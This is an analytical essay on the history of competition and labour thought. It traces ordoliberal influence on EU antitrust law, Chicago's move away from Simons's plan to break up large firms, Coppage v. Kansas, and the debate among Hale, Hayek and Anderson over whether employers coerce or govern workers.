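The 1957 treaty founding the European Economic Community banned cartels in Article 85 and the abuse of a dominant position in Article 86. In *Law and Competition in Twentieth Century Europe* (1998), the legal historian David Gerber argued that ordoliberal thought had done much to shape these rules and their enforcement. The first European commissioner for competition, Hans von der Groeben, was a German with ordoliberal sympathies, and Mestmäcker advised the Commission. Heil and Vorbrugg also wrote that German legislation had influenced the European rules.

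The treaty's drafters could not have copied the German Act directly, because the six governments signed the treaty in March 1957, four months before the Act passed. But German negotiators knew the Act's drafts, which had been circulating for years. Other scholars trace the treaty's competition rules to America. Segreto and Wubs quote Marie-Laure Djelic, who found "direct and unmistakable American origins" in European antitrust law by way of the coal and steel treaty of 1951. The legal scholar Pinar Akman concluded from the negotiating records of Article 86 that its drafters cared mainly about efficiency and protecting customers from exploitation, and that the ordoliberal influence was slight.

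Akman's evidence is strong against Gerber's account of the treaty's drafting but weaker against his account of what came later. In the Continental Can case of 1973, the European Court of Justice held that a dominant firm could commit an abuse by buying a competitor, because the treaty also protects the structure of competition on which consumers depend. An ordoliberal could have reasoned this way, but so could an American judge of the 1960s, so the resemblance between the doctrines is weak evidence of ordoliberal influence.

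In *The Making and Unmaking of Ordoliberal Language* (2023), the historian Anselm Küsters tried to measure ordoliberal influence on European competition law by using computer analysis to trace the school's vocabulary through legal texts. He found that the vocabulary faded in the 2000s, as the Commission adopted what it called a more economic approach and asked more often how conduct affected prices and consumers. Word counts are better evidence of influence than a few selected quotations, but lawyers can keep a school's rules after dropping its vocabulary, or repeat the vocabulary out of habit.

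The argument over whether the tradition is ending has since moved to mergers. In 2019 the Commission blocked a merger of the train businesses of Siemens and Alstom, and the German economics minister, Erhard's successor in office, joined France in asking for rules more favourable to European champions. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, recommended in a 2024 report that merger decisions give more weight to innovation and security. In May 2025 the Commission opened a review of its merger guidelines and asked how they should treat scale and resilience. Supporters of larger firms say Europe needs them to compete with America and China. Bücher's panel made much the same argument about chemicals in 1950. Regulation of digital markets has moved in the opposite direction. Section 19a of the German Act and the European Union's Digital Markets Act follow reasoning Eucken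 might have recognised, imposing special duties on the largest platforms without waiting for proof of abuse.

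## Henry Simons's 1934 plan to break up large firms, and why Chicago dropped it

Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, proposed breaking up large American firms in his 1934 pamphlet *A Positive Program for Laissez Faire*. Van Horn, in *Chicago's Shifting Attitude Toward Concentrations of Business Power (1934–1962)*, reports that it sold nearly 24,000 copies by late 1949. Its young admirers included Milton Friedman and George Stigler, who later led a Chicago School known for its tolerance of large firms.

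### A ceiling on size

Simons held that political liberty can survive only in a competitive economy, and he called monopoly "the great enemy of democracy". He used the term for any organised group that could shut out competition, including giant corporations, trade associations and trade unions. If the state left such groups alone, he expected them to take over part of its authority. If it tolerated them but set their prices and wages itself, it would have to settle conflicts too bitter for any legislature, and he thought that would end in dictatorship. He concluded that the state had to keep such groups from gaining power.

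He also thought that a fair distribution of power mattered at least as much as a fair distribution of income. Outside the utilities, he saw no reasonable excuse for a corporation worth a hundred million dollars. Even if giant combinations did save money, he wanted to give up the savings for more freedom and equality. This willingness to sacrifice efficiency to disperse power is the kind of evidence Deutscher's thesis needs. But Simons expected to lose little efficiency, because he thought few giant firms needed their size to produce cheaply. He attributed their growth to promoters' profits, personal ambition and the advantages of monopoly.

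The pamphlet, reprinted after his death in *Economic Policy for a Free Society* (1948), proposed these rules for corporations:

- Only the federal government could charter ordinary corporations, and existing state charters would lapse.
- No manufacturing or trading company could own securities of another.
- The law would cap the property any corporation could own, and the Federal Trade Commission would set limits for each industry low enough to stop one company from dominating it.
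- Investment companies could hold shares in operating companies but could not vote them.
- Nobody could be an officer of two companies in the same line of business.
- A company could issue only two or three simple kinds of security, and its debts could not exceed about 20 per cent of its assets.

In a note Simons tentatively suggested that no firm in a major industry should control more than 5 per cent of its output. He wanted competition to work even if every firm reached the limit, which would leave twenty firms in each industry. He admitted that industries would be hard to define. For example, a firm with 5 per cent of all shoe production might make every ski boot in the country.

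Since 1911 American courts had applied a "rule of reason", which condemned only unreasonable restraints of trade. Simons wanted to abolish it and to forbid substantial monopoly power "regardless of how reasonably that power may appear to be exercised". This comes close to Pettit's point that the powerful can dominate others even when they behave well. Simons was not speaking for small shopkeepers, since he welcomed chain stores and mail-order houses, which he thought offered great economies and raised no real problem of monopoly.

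### Railroads, unions and the state

Simons considered the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railroads, unusually competent and honest. He still called its system of freight charges preposterous and blamed it for keeping rates rigid in the Depression. Because even a good commission had done no better, he saw no future in regulating private monopolies and concluded that every industry should be either competitive or publicly owned. He was less committed to public ownership than this suggests. Van Horn found that Simons privately called the proposal a "low, debating trick", and in a 1936 paper Simons said he had no genuine enthusiasm for it. He mainly wanted to stop people from treating railroad regulation as a model for other industries.

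Simons objected to unions for much the same reason as cartels. A union that raises pay in a skilled trade reduces the number of jobs there, he argued, and the workers it shuts out have to compete for worse ones. He thought the gains went to "labor's aristocracy". But he said that unions without monopoly power could be invaluable, partly because they protected individual workers from arbitrary and oppressive treatment. By 1941 he considered unions the most serious monopoly problem. He knew of no important case of monopsony, the market power of a buyer, which lets an employer hold wages down. His case against unions is much weaker if employers compete less than he assumed.

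Simons also changed his reason for opposing monopoly in the 1936 paper. "I am, indeed, not much distressed about private monopoly power," he wrote. He expected competition to punish monopolists well enough if the government stayed out, but he worried that monopolists would ask the government for protection and that each favour would lead to others. This, he said, was the compelling reason to stamp out private monopoly.

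Simons never gave up his attack on size, and as late as 1943 he described giant corporations as political bodies run by lawyers and bankers. But in 1936 he treated private power mostly as a route to state power. Anyone who accepted that argument, and also believed the state could refuse to help monopolists, did not need his plan to break up large firms.

### Two papers at Mont Pèlerin

Simons died in 1946. On 1 April 1947 his friend Aaron Director, an economist at Chicago's law school, presented much of his programme at the founding meeting of the Mont Pelerin Society. Director wanted to limit the size and activities of corporations, forbid harmful mergers, shorten patents and enforce the antitrust laws more vigorously. He warned that foreign competition was not enough, and that England had many monopolies because it had relied on free trade to prevent them.

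Eucken spoke in the same session, probably in German with Hayek translating, according to Kolev and Horn's *Walter Eucken on Competitive Order at the Founding Meeting*. He argued that antitrust law could never remove monopolies at the root, because they also grew out of company, patent and trademark law. An essay in ProMarket, a publication of Chicago's Stigler Center, calls the two papers "stunningly similar". *The conjoint quest for a liberal positive program* (Köhler and Kolev, 2011) treats the older Chicago economists, Freiburg and Hayek as working on one project.

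Eucken disagreed with Simons about unavoidable monopolies such as electricity networks. He called a state takeover "the worst solution", because a finance minister can always charge monopoly prices with a clear conscience when the money goes to the taxpayer. He preferred private ownership under his as-if rule. Simons distrusted regulation, having watched American commissions regulate railroads and utilities, while Eucken distrusted state ownership and said that the managers of Germany's former cartels were now running its state monopolies. They also differed about unions. Eucken told the meeting that trade unionists on a commission in the French zone had signed a report with passages favouring competition, and he hoped to win over more of them.

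### The Free Market Study

Director was by then running the Free Market Study, a research group at Chicago that met from 1946 to about 1952. The Volker Fund, a Kansas City foundation under the businessman Harold Luhnow, paid for it. Luhnow wanted an American version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom*, and Hayek steered his interest towards Chicago. Kolasky (2021) reports that Hayek also helped persuade the university's president to bring Director back to lead the study. The Fund was large for its time, with a net income of $1.2 million in 1952, according to ProMarket.

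The group began with Simons's ideas. Director's outline called for limits on corporate size. Friedman suggested that company directors own more of their firms, partly because this would eliminate holding companies and make mergers harder. Edward Levi, a law professor in the group, took part in a 1947 radio discussion with James Martin, the former chief of the Decartelization Branch in Germany, and praised him for being willing to "go against size as such".

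But Director had told the group in November 1946 that concentrated American industry might be inefficient and help to perpetuate inequality, or might be mostly competitive and put resources to good use. At Mont Pèlerin he still took the first view. Then Warren Nutter, a doctoral student he helped to supervise, measured monopoly in American industry between 1899 and 1939 and found no significant increase. In a 1950 book review, Director wrote that the "corroding influence of competition" tended to destroy monopoly. A year later he argued that competition could control even very large corporations.

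Nutter had answered the socialists who said monopoly was bound to grow until the state had to take it over, but he had not shown that monopolies erode. The extent of monopoly could stay the same for forty years because old monopolies disappeared as fast as new ones formed, or because the same firms stayed on top.

Director wrote little, and his argument has to be pieced together from his own work and that of his students:

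1. A monopolist's high profits attract competitors.
2. It can keep them out only with the law's help, through a tariff, licence or patent, or by its own conduct.
3. Its own conduct rarely works. Selling below cost loses too much money, and most other practices only collect profits that its existing position already allowed.
4. So a monopoly seldom lasts unless the state supports it.
5. The state should therefore withdraw its support and stop worrying about size.

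The third step, the argument that tying one product to another brings a firm no extra power, surprised most antitrust lawyers. Suppose one firm makes a printing machine that, with ink, is worth $1,000 a year to a customer, and anyone can buy ink for $100. The firm can charge $900 for the machine. If it makes customers buy its own ink for $300, they will pay only $700 for the machine. The firm then receives $100 more, but that is only the market price of the ink it now has to supply. This assumes that the other ink makers stay in business. In 1990 the economist Michael Whinston showed that tying can be profitable when it takes away sales that rivals need to cover their fixed costs.

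### McGee's study of Standard Oil

The obvious objection to Director's argument was Standard Oil, which the Supreme Court broke up in 1911. The journalist Ida Tarbell had reported that it sold oil at a loss where it had competitors and at a large profit where it had none. John McGee, who worked on the Antitrust Project that Director and Levi ran after the Free Market Study, reexamined the case using economic reasoning and the roughly 12,000-page trial record (McGee 1958).

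He reasoned that predatory pricing costs the predator more than the victim. If a refiner sells 900 barrels a day and its rival sells 100, a price one dollar below cost loses the refiner $900 a day and the rival only $100. The rival can also close for a while and reopen when the price goes up. Buying the rival is cheaper, and before 1890 it was legal. McGee then went through the alleged price wars in the record and concluded that the evidence did not show Standard Oil using predatory pricing.

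The comparison of losses leaves out the effect on other rivals. A refiner that ruins one competitor may frighten others into selling cheaply. The economist Malcolm Burns tested this in 1986 on 43 firms that the American Tobacco Company had bought between 1891 and 1906. He found that alleged predation lowered the price the company paid both for its victims and for firms that sold out peacefully. So predation can make rivals cheaper to buy, although McGee had treated predation and buying as alternatives.

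McGee's reading of the record is also in doubt. Dalton and Esposito (2007), in *Predatory Price Cutting and Standard Oil*, re-examined the record and found "considerable evidence" of predatory pricing. The legal scholar Christopher Leslie later called McGee's method flawed and his motives ideological, and accused him of distorting the law. Wright (2013), in *What Would Predatory Pricing Law be without John McGee?*, denied that McGee had distorted the law. In 2025, the Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil* still cited McGee's finding as sound.

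McGee showed that a price cut which hurts a rival is not proof of predation, and that a predator needs some way to recover its losses. In 1993 the Supreme Court required plaintiffs in such cases to show that the defendant was likely to recover them. McGee did not show that predation is always irrational, and the facts about Standard Oil remain disputed. Even if he was right about Standard Oil, the company had gained control of most American refining through acquisitions, and oil producers and independent refiners still had to deal with it.

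### Stigler and Bork

Stigler changed his mind more slowly than Director. In 1950 he told a congressional committee that the government should break up US Steel. In his 1952 *Fortune* article "The Case Against Big Business", he argued that industries with a few giant firms compete weakly and that giant firms encourage giant unions and more government control. Like Simons, he thought breaking up giant firms was a conservative policy.

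Stigler moved to Chicago in 1958. In 1964 he published a theory of why firms find it hard to keep prices up together. Each gains by secretly undercutting the others, who often cannot tell. In 1971 he argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Simons and Eucken had said much the same about regulation, but they concluded that the state should prevent private power from forming, whereas Stigler thought it should have fewer favours to hand out.

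In 1968 a presidential task force under Phil Neal, the dean of Chicago's law school, proposed reducing the largest firms in highly concentrated industries to 12 per cent of the market each. Robert Bork, a law professor who had worked on the Antitrust Project, dissented. The next year a task force under Stigler declined to endorse such breakups on the basis of existing knowledge, a much more cautious position than claiming that large firms had proved harmless.

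Bork and Ward Bowman, another member of the project, had attacked antitrust law in *Fortune*. Giocoli (2022) notes in *The Chicago School and the Irrelevance of Predation* that they relied on just two authorities, Director and McGee. Bork supplied the legal standard in a 1966 article and in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), arguing that Congress had passed the Sherman Act for consumer welfare alone. He wrote that a business practice can make production more efficient or restrict output, and that judges should forbid it only if it restricts output without a larger gain in efficiency.

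Bork's definition of "consumer welfare" included the gains of the firm's owners. Suppose a merger cuts a product's cost from $10 to $8 but raises its price from $10 to $11, and sales fall from 100 to 90. Buyers lose about $95, and the firm gains $270. His standard would allow the merger because total wealth rises, while a standard that counted only buyers would forbid it. In 1979 the Supreme Court adopted his phrase, calling the Sherman Act a "consumer welfare prescription", and courts and officials later read the phrase mostly as a protection for buyers.

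Bork's argument is weak as history. Sherman's speech had attacked the trusts' power as well as their prices, and the legal scholar Robert Lande argued in 1982 that Congress mainly wanted to stop trusts from taking money from consumers. Bork's definition offsets that loss against the owners' gain. He argued more convincingly that judges have no principled way to decide how much more people should pay to keep small producers independent, and so should leave that choice to elected legislators. Simons could have agreed, since he wanted Congress to write his limits into law.

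### Why Chicago changed its mind

New evidence explains only part of the change, because most of it came too late. Director had changed his view by 1950 or 1951, before McGee's study and most of the statistical work on concentration. He had Nutter's results by then, but they did not support so broad a conclusion. Jacob Viner, who had taught at Chicago and shared Simons's liberalism, attacked big business again in a 1959 lecture in Simons's memory, so the evidence did not force a liberal economist to change sides.

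Van Horn attributes the change to the fight against socialism and government regulation. A liberal who admits that monopolies last must either break them up or hand them over to the state, but one who thinks they erode can leave them alone. This explanation fits the timing and Director's stated aim of finding a liberalism strong enough to resist collectivism. But Simons also feared the state, which was why he wanted to break up large firms. For Director to abandon the plan, he had to stop fearing large firms too, and Nutter's finding seems to have been enough to persuade him because he was already looking for a reason.

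The explanation that business funding changed Chicago's view invites the most suspicion and is the hardest to test. Luhnow ran a company and disliked government, but Director's group spent his Fund's money on Simons's agenda for about three years, so it is unlikely that the Fund had ordered a defence of corporations. Money probably did more to spread the new view than to produce it, because the Fund also supported the Antitrust Project, which gave Bork, Bowman and McGee time to develop that view.

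Some of what Simons believed was wrong. Nutter's figures undercut the fear that monopoly was steadily spreading. In 1973 the economist Harold Demsetz found that in concentrated industries the large firms earned high profits but the small ones did not. Collusion would have raised small firms' profits too, so he inferred that the large firms had lower costs. Simons's 5 per cent limit would also have been too low for some industries. In a 1956 study of twenty industries, Joe Bain estimated that an efficient plant usually needed less than 5 per cent of national capacity, but that one making tractors or typewriters needed at least 10 per cent.

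These findings imply a higher cost for Simons's plan, but he had said he would accept a cost. Nobody at Chicago showed that large firms lacked power over the people who dealt with them, or that such power did no harm when prices were low. Director came closest by arguing that monopolies soon disappear, since a short-lived monopoly cannot dominate anyone for long. But Standard Oil held about 90 per cent of refining around 1880 and still had more than 60 per cent when the Supreme Court broke it up in 1911. A refiner who faced it in 1880 could have worked a whole career without seeing competition end its dominance.

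## Coppage v. Kansas and the employer as a private government

Simons objected to unions as monopolies, but he granted that they could protect a worker from arbitrary treatment by an employer. In 1911 T. B. Coppage, a superintendent for the St. Louis & San Francisco Railway in Kansas, told a switchman named Hedges to give up that protection or lose his job. Hedges belonged to the Switchmen's Union of North America, and Coppage asked him to sign a promise to leave it for as long as he worked for the company. Hedges refused, and Coppage dismissed him.

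Kansas had made such demands a crime in 1903, punishable by a fine of at least $50 or at least 30 days in jail. A local court convicted Coppage. The state's supreme court upheld the conviction, reasoning that an employer has no right "to dominate the life" of an employee in matters that do not affect the work. In *Coppage v. State of Kansas* (1915), the US Supreme Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three.

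### The job or the union

Justice Mahlon Pitney's majority opinion started from Adair v. United States (1908). The Court had held there that an employer may dismiss a worker for belonging to a union, just as a worker may quit because the employer hires non-union men. If the Frisco could dismiss Hedges for his membership, Pitney reasoned, it could also offer him the choice of leaving the union instead. He thought this franker than keeping the condition secret until the company wanted to enforce it. Unions could refuse to admit men who worked alongside non-members, and he saw no reason to hold employers to a stricter rule.

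Pitney found no coercion. Hedges was an adult of sound mind, he could quit whenever he liked, and nobody had put any other pressure on him. Leaving the union would have cost him insurance benefits worth $1,500, but Pitney held that a choice can be free even if one option is expensive. The Kansas judges had said that workers usually lack the money to be as independent in bargaining as employers are. Pitney agreed, but replied that there will be "inequalities of fortune" wherever there is private property. In his view, a state that protects property and contract must accept those inequalities as legitimate, so it may not restrict contracts just to reduce them.

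Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes argued in a one-paragraph dissent that a worker might reasonably believe that only a union could get him a fair contract. A legislature could act on that belief, he wrote, to create the "equality of position between the parties in which liberty of contract begins".

Justice William Day, joined by Charles Evans Hughes, argued that the right to dismiss a worker does not include the right to demand any promise the employer likes. He asked whether a company could make its workers promise never to sue it, to stay out of the National Guard or not to join a particular political party. He also asked why an employer's right to insist on such a promise was more sacred than his right to agree on prices with a competitor, which the law already denied him. Böhm later made much the same comparison in the other direction when he argued that a cartel abuses freedom of contract.

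The Kansas law was narrower than this debate suggests. Day pointed out that it still let employers dismiss anyone at will. If Coppage had fired Hedges for being in the union, without asking him to sign the agreement, he would apparently have committed no crime. The law would have kept the railway from making its whole workforce promise to stay out of the union, which mattered to the union, but each switchman would still have depended on the superintendent's goodwill.

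Thirteen other states and Puerto Rico had passed similar laws, and the ruling meant those could not stand either. In 1932 Congress made workers' promises not to join a union unenforceable in federal courts. In 1935 it forbade most private employers to dismiss workers for joining a union, and the Supreme Court upheld that law two years later. Congress left in place the general rule that an employer may dismiss a worker for any reason the law does not specifically forbid.

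### Hale's penniless worker

Pitney treated the bargain between Hedges and the railway as existing before the Kansas legislature interfered with it. Robert Hale, who taught legal economics at Columbia University, disputed that view, though he was directly criticizing a textbook by the economist Thomas Nixon Carver. Carver wanted the government to stop private people from compelling one another and otherwise to leave most economic matters alone. Hale (1923), in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, replied that the economy Carver favored was already full of compulsion, and that the law supplied most of it.

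Hale argued that when a government protects property, it enforces the owner's legal right to exclude everyone else. Carver had said that it merely stops people from using force against owners, but the law also forbids quietly picking up another person's tools, which takes no force. The owner can lift the ban for anyone he chooses, on conditions he sets. The owner of a bag of peanuts lifts it for five cents, and a factory owner lets people use his machines if they work on his terms and give up any claim to what they make.

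Hale then considered a man who owns nothing. He has to eat, but the law forbids him to eat food that belongs to someone else. He cannot grow his own or make things to sell, because other people own all the fields and equipment. The owners will lift these restrictions for money, but he has none until he works for one of them. "It is the law that coerces him into wage-work under penalty of starvation," Hale wrote. The man can choose which employer to obey, but he has to obey one. The Knights of Labor had already complained of this dependence on employers as a group, and Hale added an account of how the law produces it.

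Hale argued that workers also coerce employers. A slave owner feeds his slaves because hungry slaves work badly, and their wishes don't influence him. An employer who pays more than bare subsistence usually does so because his workers could leave or stop work, and Hale saw this pressure as coercion. Customers put pressure on the employer by threatening not to buy. Hale described everyone's income as "the price paid for not using one's coercive weapons". The law gives people most of these weapons, and Hale thought it could distribute them differently, or let owners use theirs only if they charged low prices, paid high wages or paid taxes that benefited people with weaker ones.

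This is a good answer to Pitney. The Frisco's power over Hedges came from rules about property and dismissal that courts and legislatures had made, so Kansas was replacing one rule with another rather than intruding on a bargain that had been free of law. But the argument does not show the Kansas rule was better. Hale insisted that to call an act coercive "is not by any means to condemn it".

Morris Cohen, a philosopher at the City College of New York, drew a more political conclusion. In *Property and Sovereignty*, a lecture to Cornell's law school, Cohen (1927) recalled that Roman lawyers distinguished *dominium*, an individual's rule over things, from *imperium*, a prince's rule over people. He thought the distinction broke down wherever people need what somebody else owns, because the owner can then make them do what he wants. He compared owners' incomes to taxes. A court that entitles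 a gas company to a 6 per cent return, for example, grants it a share of what other people will produce. He also said that the Supreme Court had in effect passed part of the state's sovereignty to private employers by giving them an absolute right to dismiss union members.

Cohen wanted to judge the power of owners by the same standards as any other government. He did not conclude that private property was wrong. He said that people always need some form of government, but that some forms are better than others.

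### A wage that moves with the rules

An invented bargain illustrates Hale's claim that the law helps to set wages. A worker's output is worth $1,200 a week to a firm. Without a deal, she can earn $200 from odd jobs, and the firm can hire a replacement who leaves it $600 a week after his wages and training. A deal is therefore worth $400 more to the two of them together than no deal. If they split that gain equally, her wage is $400, which is her $200 plus half the gain, and the firm keeps $800.

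The table changes only the legal rules. She works as hard and as well in every row.

| Rules | She gets without a deal | The firm gets without a deal | Her wage | The firm keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | $200 | $600 | $400 | $800 |
| Employers may share a blacklist that bars her from other work | $0 | $600 | $300 | $900 |
| The state pays $400 a week to anyone without work | $400 | $600 | $500 | $700 |
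| The firm may not replace strikers, and earns only $200 while she is out | $200 | $200 | $600 | $600 |
| Benefit and strike rule together | $400 | $200 | $700 | $500 |

The wage in the table changes without anyone having to strike or claim a benefit, because each side knows what the other could do. Someone who saw only the signed contracts would find a voluntary agreement in all five rows.

Actual wages respond to benefits much less than the table suggests. In the table, each extra dollar of benefit raises the wage by 50 cents. Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and two colleagues (2020) studied four large reforms of unemployment benefits in Austria and found that wages rose by less than one cent per extra dollar, and they could rule out a rise of more than three cents. One likely reason is that few people with a job would quit to live on benefits, so employers need not worry that they will.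 Strike rules seem to matter more. Peter Cramton, Morley Gunderson and Joseph Tracy (1999) examined large private-sector contracts in Canada between 1967 and 1993 and found that bans on replacement workers shifted money from employers to unions but also made disputes more costly. So Hale seems to have been right that the law can change wages, but a legal right adds little to a worker's pay if the employer doubts that she would use it.

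### Hayek's desert spring

In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek defined coercion much more narrowly than Hale, who included bargaining pressure. For Hayek, coercion meant threatening people with harm to bring about particular conduct, so that their actions serve someone else's will. Under this definition, a famous painter who refuses to paint a portrait for less than an enormous fee coerces nobody. A monopolist usually doesn't coerce anyone either, because people can do without the product.

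Hayek's exception is the owner of a spring in an oasis. People settle there expecting to buy water at a reasonable price, but then another spring dries up and they must do whatever the owner demands or die. He called this a clear case of coercion and suggested preventing such cases by requiring the monopolist to treat all customers alike.

Hayek thought an employer was normally like the painter, because he could take away only one opportunity among many. He allowed exceptions during acute unemployment and in places like a mining town, where a manager may exercise "an entirely arbitrary and capricious tyranny" over a man he dislikes. He considered such conditions rare in a prosperous competitive society. He argued that a socialist state would have far more power of this kind if it were the only employer. Hale had written that moving control of a plant from its owner to public officials would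 neither increase nor reduce the constraint the government helps to exercise. Hayek's example shows a weakness in this claim, since it matters a great deal to a worker whether there are a hundred employers or one.

Ronald Hamowy, a younger libertarian who had studied with Hayek, attacked Hayek's definition of coercion. *Hamowy's Critique of Hayek's Concept of Freedom* describes a host who invites a guest to a party on condition that the guest washes all the silver and china. Hamowy argued that if the guest cares enough about social prestige, this too is coercion by Hayek's definition. *Hayek's Response to Hamowy's Critique* tightened the definition so that a person is coerced only if the other's action leaves him worse off than he would have been without it. A conditional invitation does not leave the guest worse off, because it adds an option.

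The spring example is hard to fit under the tighter definition, because an owner who sells water at a terrible price still leaves a thirsty man better off than if he sold none. Hayek answered that people in an oasis believe they have a right to count on the water, so refusing to sell it on ordinary terms is itself a harm. He said the same of the only doctor who could perform an urgent operation.

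Hale had already seen the problem with this kind of answer. Whether a demand counts as a threat or an offer depends on what the person making it already owes. If a driver asks a pedestrian for $1,000 to steer around him, everyone calls it a threat, because the driver already has a duty to steer around people. But if only breaches of legal duty count as coercion, then every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, whatever its laws allow owners to do. Hayek's spring owner coerces people because Hayek thinks he owes them water. The Kansas legislature thought employers owed workers the freedom to join a union, and Hayek's definition alone doesn't show that it was mistaken.

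Hayek's other objection is harder for Hale to answer. He warned that coercion can be defined so broadly that it becomes "an all-pervasive and unavoidable phenomenon". The libertarian philosopher Matt Zwolinski develops the point in *Are Markets Coercive?* (2026), a summary of his paper of the same name. Like property rights, the right to control one's own body is a right to exclude others that the state enforces. By Hale's reasoning, a person who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient who needs it. Zwolinski argues that if coercion is everywhere, we cannot use the word to identify the arrangements that deserve criticism.

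A defender of Hale can accept the kidney example. Hale was one of the legal realists, American lawyers who held that courts make policy choices when they claim to be applying neutral principles. He wanted "coercion" to carry no moral judgment, so that lawyers could no longer object to a minimum wage merely because it was coercive. Once they admit that the existing rules are coercive too, they have to compare the effects of those rules with the effects of a minimum wage. Hale also allowed that one set of rules may give people more real power to do what they want than another, much as traffic police restrict drivers but help them get around faster.

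This reply saves Hale's argument against the Supreme Court, but it means he cannot show that a worker is unfree by showing that her employer coerces her. Zwolinski proposes keeping Hale's description and judging each case by how serious the coercion is. He worries about company towns and labour markets where one buyer has most of the power, and much less about competitive markets with a decent safety net. This brings him close to Pettit on the importance of alternatives, though Pettit would also ask whether anyone can check the employer.

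### Anderson's communist dictatorships

Elizabeth Anderson answers that at work the worker usually cannot. Anderson's *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), a pair of lectures at Princeton, sets out the argument she published with replies from critics in 2017 as *Private Government*. She takes a government to exist wherever some people can give others orders in some part of their lives and punish them for disobeying. She calls a matter private to the people who may keep others out of it and need not explain it to them. A government is therefore private, in relation to the people it rules, if it can treat its orders and punishments as none of their business. A dictatorship can be a private government in this sense, and a firm can be a public one if its workers have a real say.

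The second chapter of Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* opens by describing a government that gives almost everyone a superior. Orders can change without notice, nobody can appeal them, and superiors are "neither elected nor removable by their inferiors". Because this government also owns all the equipment and plans production centrally, Anderson calls it a communist dictatorship, then reveals that she is describing the ordinary American firm. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes that the philosopher Christopher McMahon had already described management and government as parts of one system of authority in a 1994 book.

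Anderson's main evidence is the rule of at-will employment, under which an employer can dismiss a worker for any reason or none, unless a law or contract forbids it. Federal law forbids dismissals on grounds such as race, sex, religion and union activity. Montana is the only state that generally requires a good reason after a trial period. *Private Government By Corporations*, an emptywheel blog post on the chapter, lists some of the reasons she says employers may use, including a worker's vote and political opinions. In one case, an employer dismissed a worker after the son of the employer's friend raped the worker's daughter.

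She also describes what employers may do short of dismissal. Apple searched its shop workers' bags, and they waited in line unpaid for up to half an hour a day. Poultry workers at Tyson could not use the toilet when they needed to. By her account, about half of American employees have had to take drug tests without being under suspicion, and millions have felt pressure from employers to support a political cause or candidate.

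The examples show that the law permits a great deal, but not how often employers do these things. The law also varies more than a short list suggests. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh found in 2012 that about half of Americans lived in places that protected at least some political speech or activity from employers. La Vie des idées (2018), a French review of books and ideas, summarized Anderson's view as the claim that corporate power over employees is "entirely dictatorial", a summary that makes no allowance for workers with union contracts, tenure or rare skills. But under her definition, as under Pettit's, unused power matters too. A worker who can lose her job over a political post has reason to hesitate before writing one, even if her employer has never read any.

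Anderson thinks few people notice this because the usual arguments for free markets date from before the Industrial Revolution. The Levellers, Smith, Thomas Paine and Abraham Lincoln expected that in a free market most men would work for themselves or soon be able to. In 1859 Lincoln described wage labour as a stage in which a prudent young man saves enough to buy his own tools or land. Smith's pin factory employed ten people. Steam power and mass production then made equipment far too expensive for the workers who used it, and most of them remained employees for life. Defenders of markets still talked about free exchange between equals, although workers now spent a few minutes agreeing to a job and then years taking orders. Anderson compares these defenders to patients who cannot perceive half of their own bodies.

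Munger, a political economist who defends markets, agrees with this part of Anderson's case. He says market advocates still make "clearly anachronistic claims" about the power of markets to make people equal, and that economists often assume an exchange is voluntary when they should ask how anyone would know. Anderson's history is less convincing about the age before factories, when many self-employed men ruled over dependants of their own.

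### Why firms have bosses

In "The Nature of the Firm" (1937), the economist Ronald Coase argued that employers direct workers because buying every task separately on the market is expensive. Someone has to find a price, negotiate and write a contract each time, so it is often cheaper to hire a person who agrees, within limits, to follow orders. Such a worker changes departments because a manager orders it, not because the price of labour has changed.

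Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz countered in 1972 that a firm has "no power of fiat, no authority, no disciplinary action" beyond what any two people have in an ordinary market. In their view, a manager who tells an employee to type a letter is like a customer who tells a grocer to sell him tuna, because both can only stop dealing with someone who refuses. They argued that firms exist to prevent slacking in teams. When several people lift a crate together, nobody can tell from the result who did less than their share. The team gains if someone watches the others and keeps whatever is left after paying them, because that person then has a reason to watch carefully.

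The comparison with the grocer fails because a grocer who loses one customer still has hundreds, like Smith's buckle-maker, while an employee who loses her employer loses her income. Anderson's answer to Coase is better still, because she can accept his theory. The theory explains why someone must coordinate the work, but not why the workers should have no say in how that person does it, let alone why that person's authority should extend to their politics or what they do at weekends.

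Looking for such power only within the firm may also miss some of it. Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, asks whether the gig economy needs new concepts. A driver who works through an app has no manager and chooses her own hours, but the company sets her fares and can close her account. The company's power resembles the marketplace owner's power over the town's sellers, and Anderson's account of a boss who gives orders describes only part of it.

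### What Cowen and Kolodny replied

The economist Tyler Cowen was one of the commentators at Princeton. In Marginal Revolution's *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (2015), he singled out her remark that most of us are "toiling under the authority of communist dictators", which he thought might be deliberate hyperbole. He argued that employers have good reasons to treat workers well, because talented people avoid firms with a bad reputation and unhappy ones leave. Workers who accept tighter control often get something in exchange, such as higher pay. And when a firm dismisses someone for online posts, it may be protecting colleagues whom he insulted, in which case a law against such dismissals would remove that protection.

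Anderson replied that Cowen was describing the upper part of the labour market. The workers with the least freedom at work, such as those in restaurants, poultry plants and garment workshops, also tend to be paid the least, so they do not seem to get much in exchange for obeying. She cites a survey in which about a quarter of American workers called their workplace a dictatorship. The figure partly supports both of them, because most workers did not choose the word, but a quarter of the workforce is tens of millions of people.

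Cowen's point about insulted colleagues is good, but it supports rules about what employers may punish more than a power to punish anything. A tribunal could uphold the dismissal of a worker who abused colleagues and overturn the dismissal of one who backed a candidate the employer opposed. The usual republican objection to his point about incentives is that an employer who behaves well because it is profitable will stop when it no longer is.

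Niko Kolodny, who suggested subordination as an alternative to Pettit's idea of domination, accepted much of Anderson's description of work but doubted that firms wrong people in the way an undemocratic state does. A worker can leave a firm more easily than a citizen can leave a country. The firm's orders cover less of life and usually concern a particular task. A democratic state also has authority over the firm, so workers have a say as voters in the rules managers must follow.

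Anderson's best-known answer to the objection that workers can quit is that Mussolini was still a dictator although Italians could emigrate. She is right that a dictatorship remains one even if people can leave. But being able to leave limits what the dictator can do, and quitting a job is normally much easier than emigrating. The comparison therefore addresses what kind of government a workplace has, but doesn't answer Kolodny's point about degree. How hard it is to quit depends on savings, local employers and, in America, often on health insurance that comes with the job.

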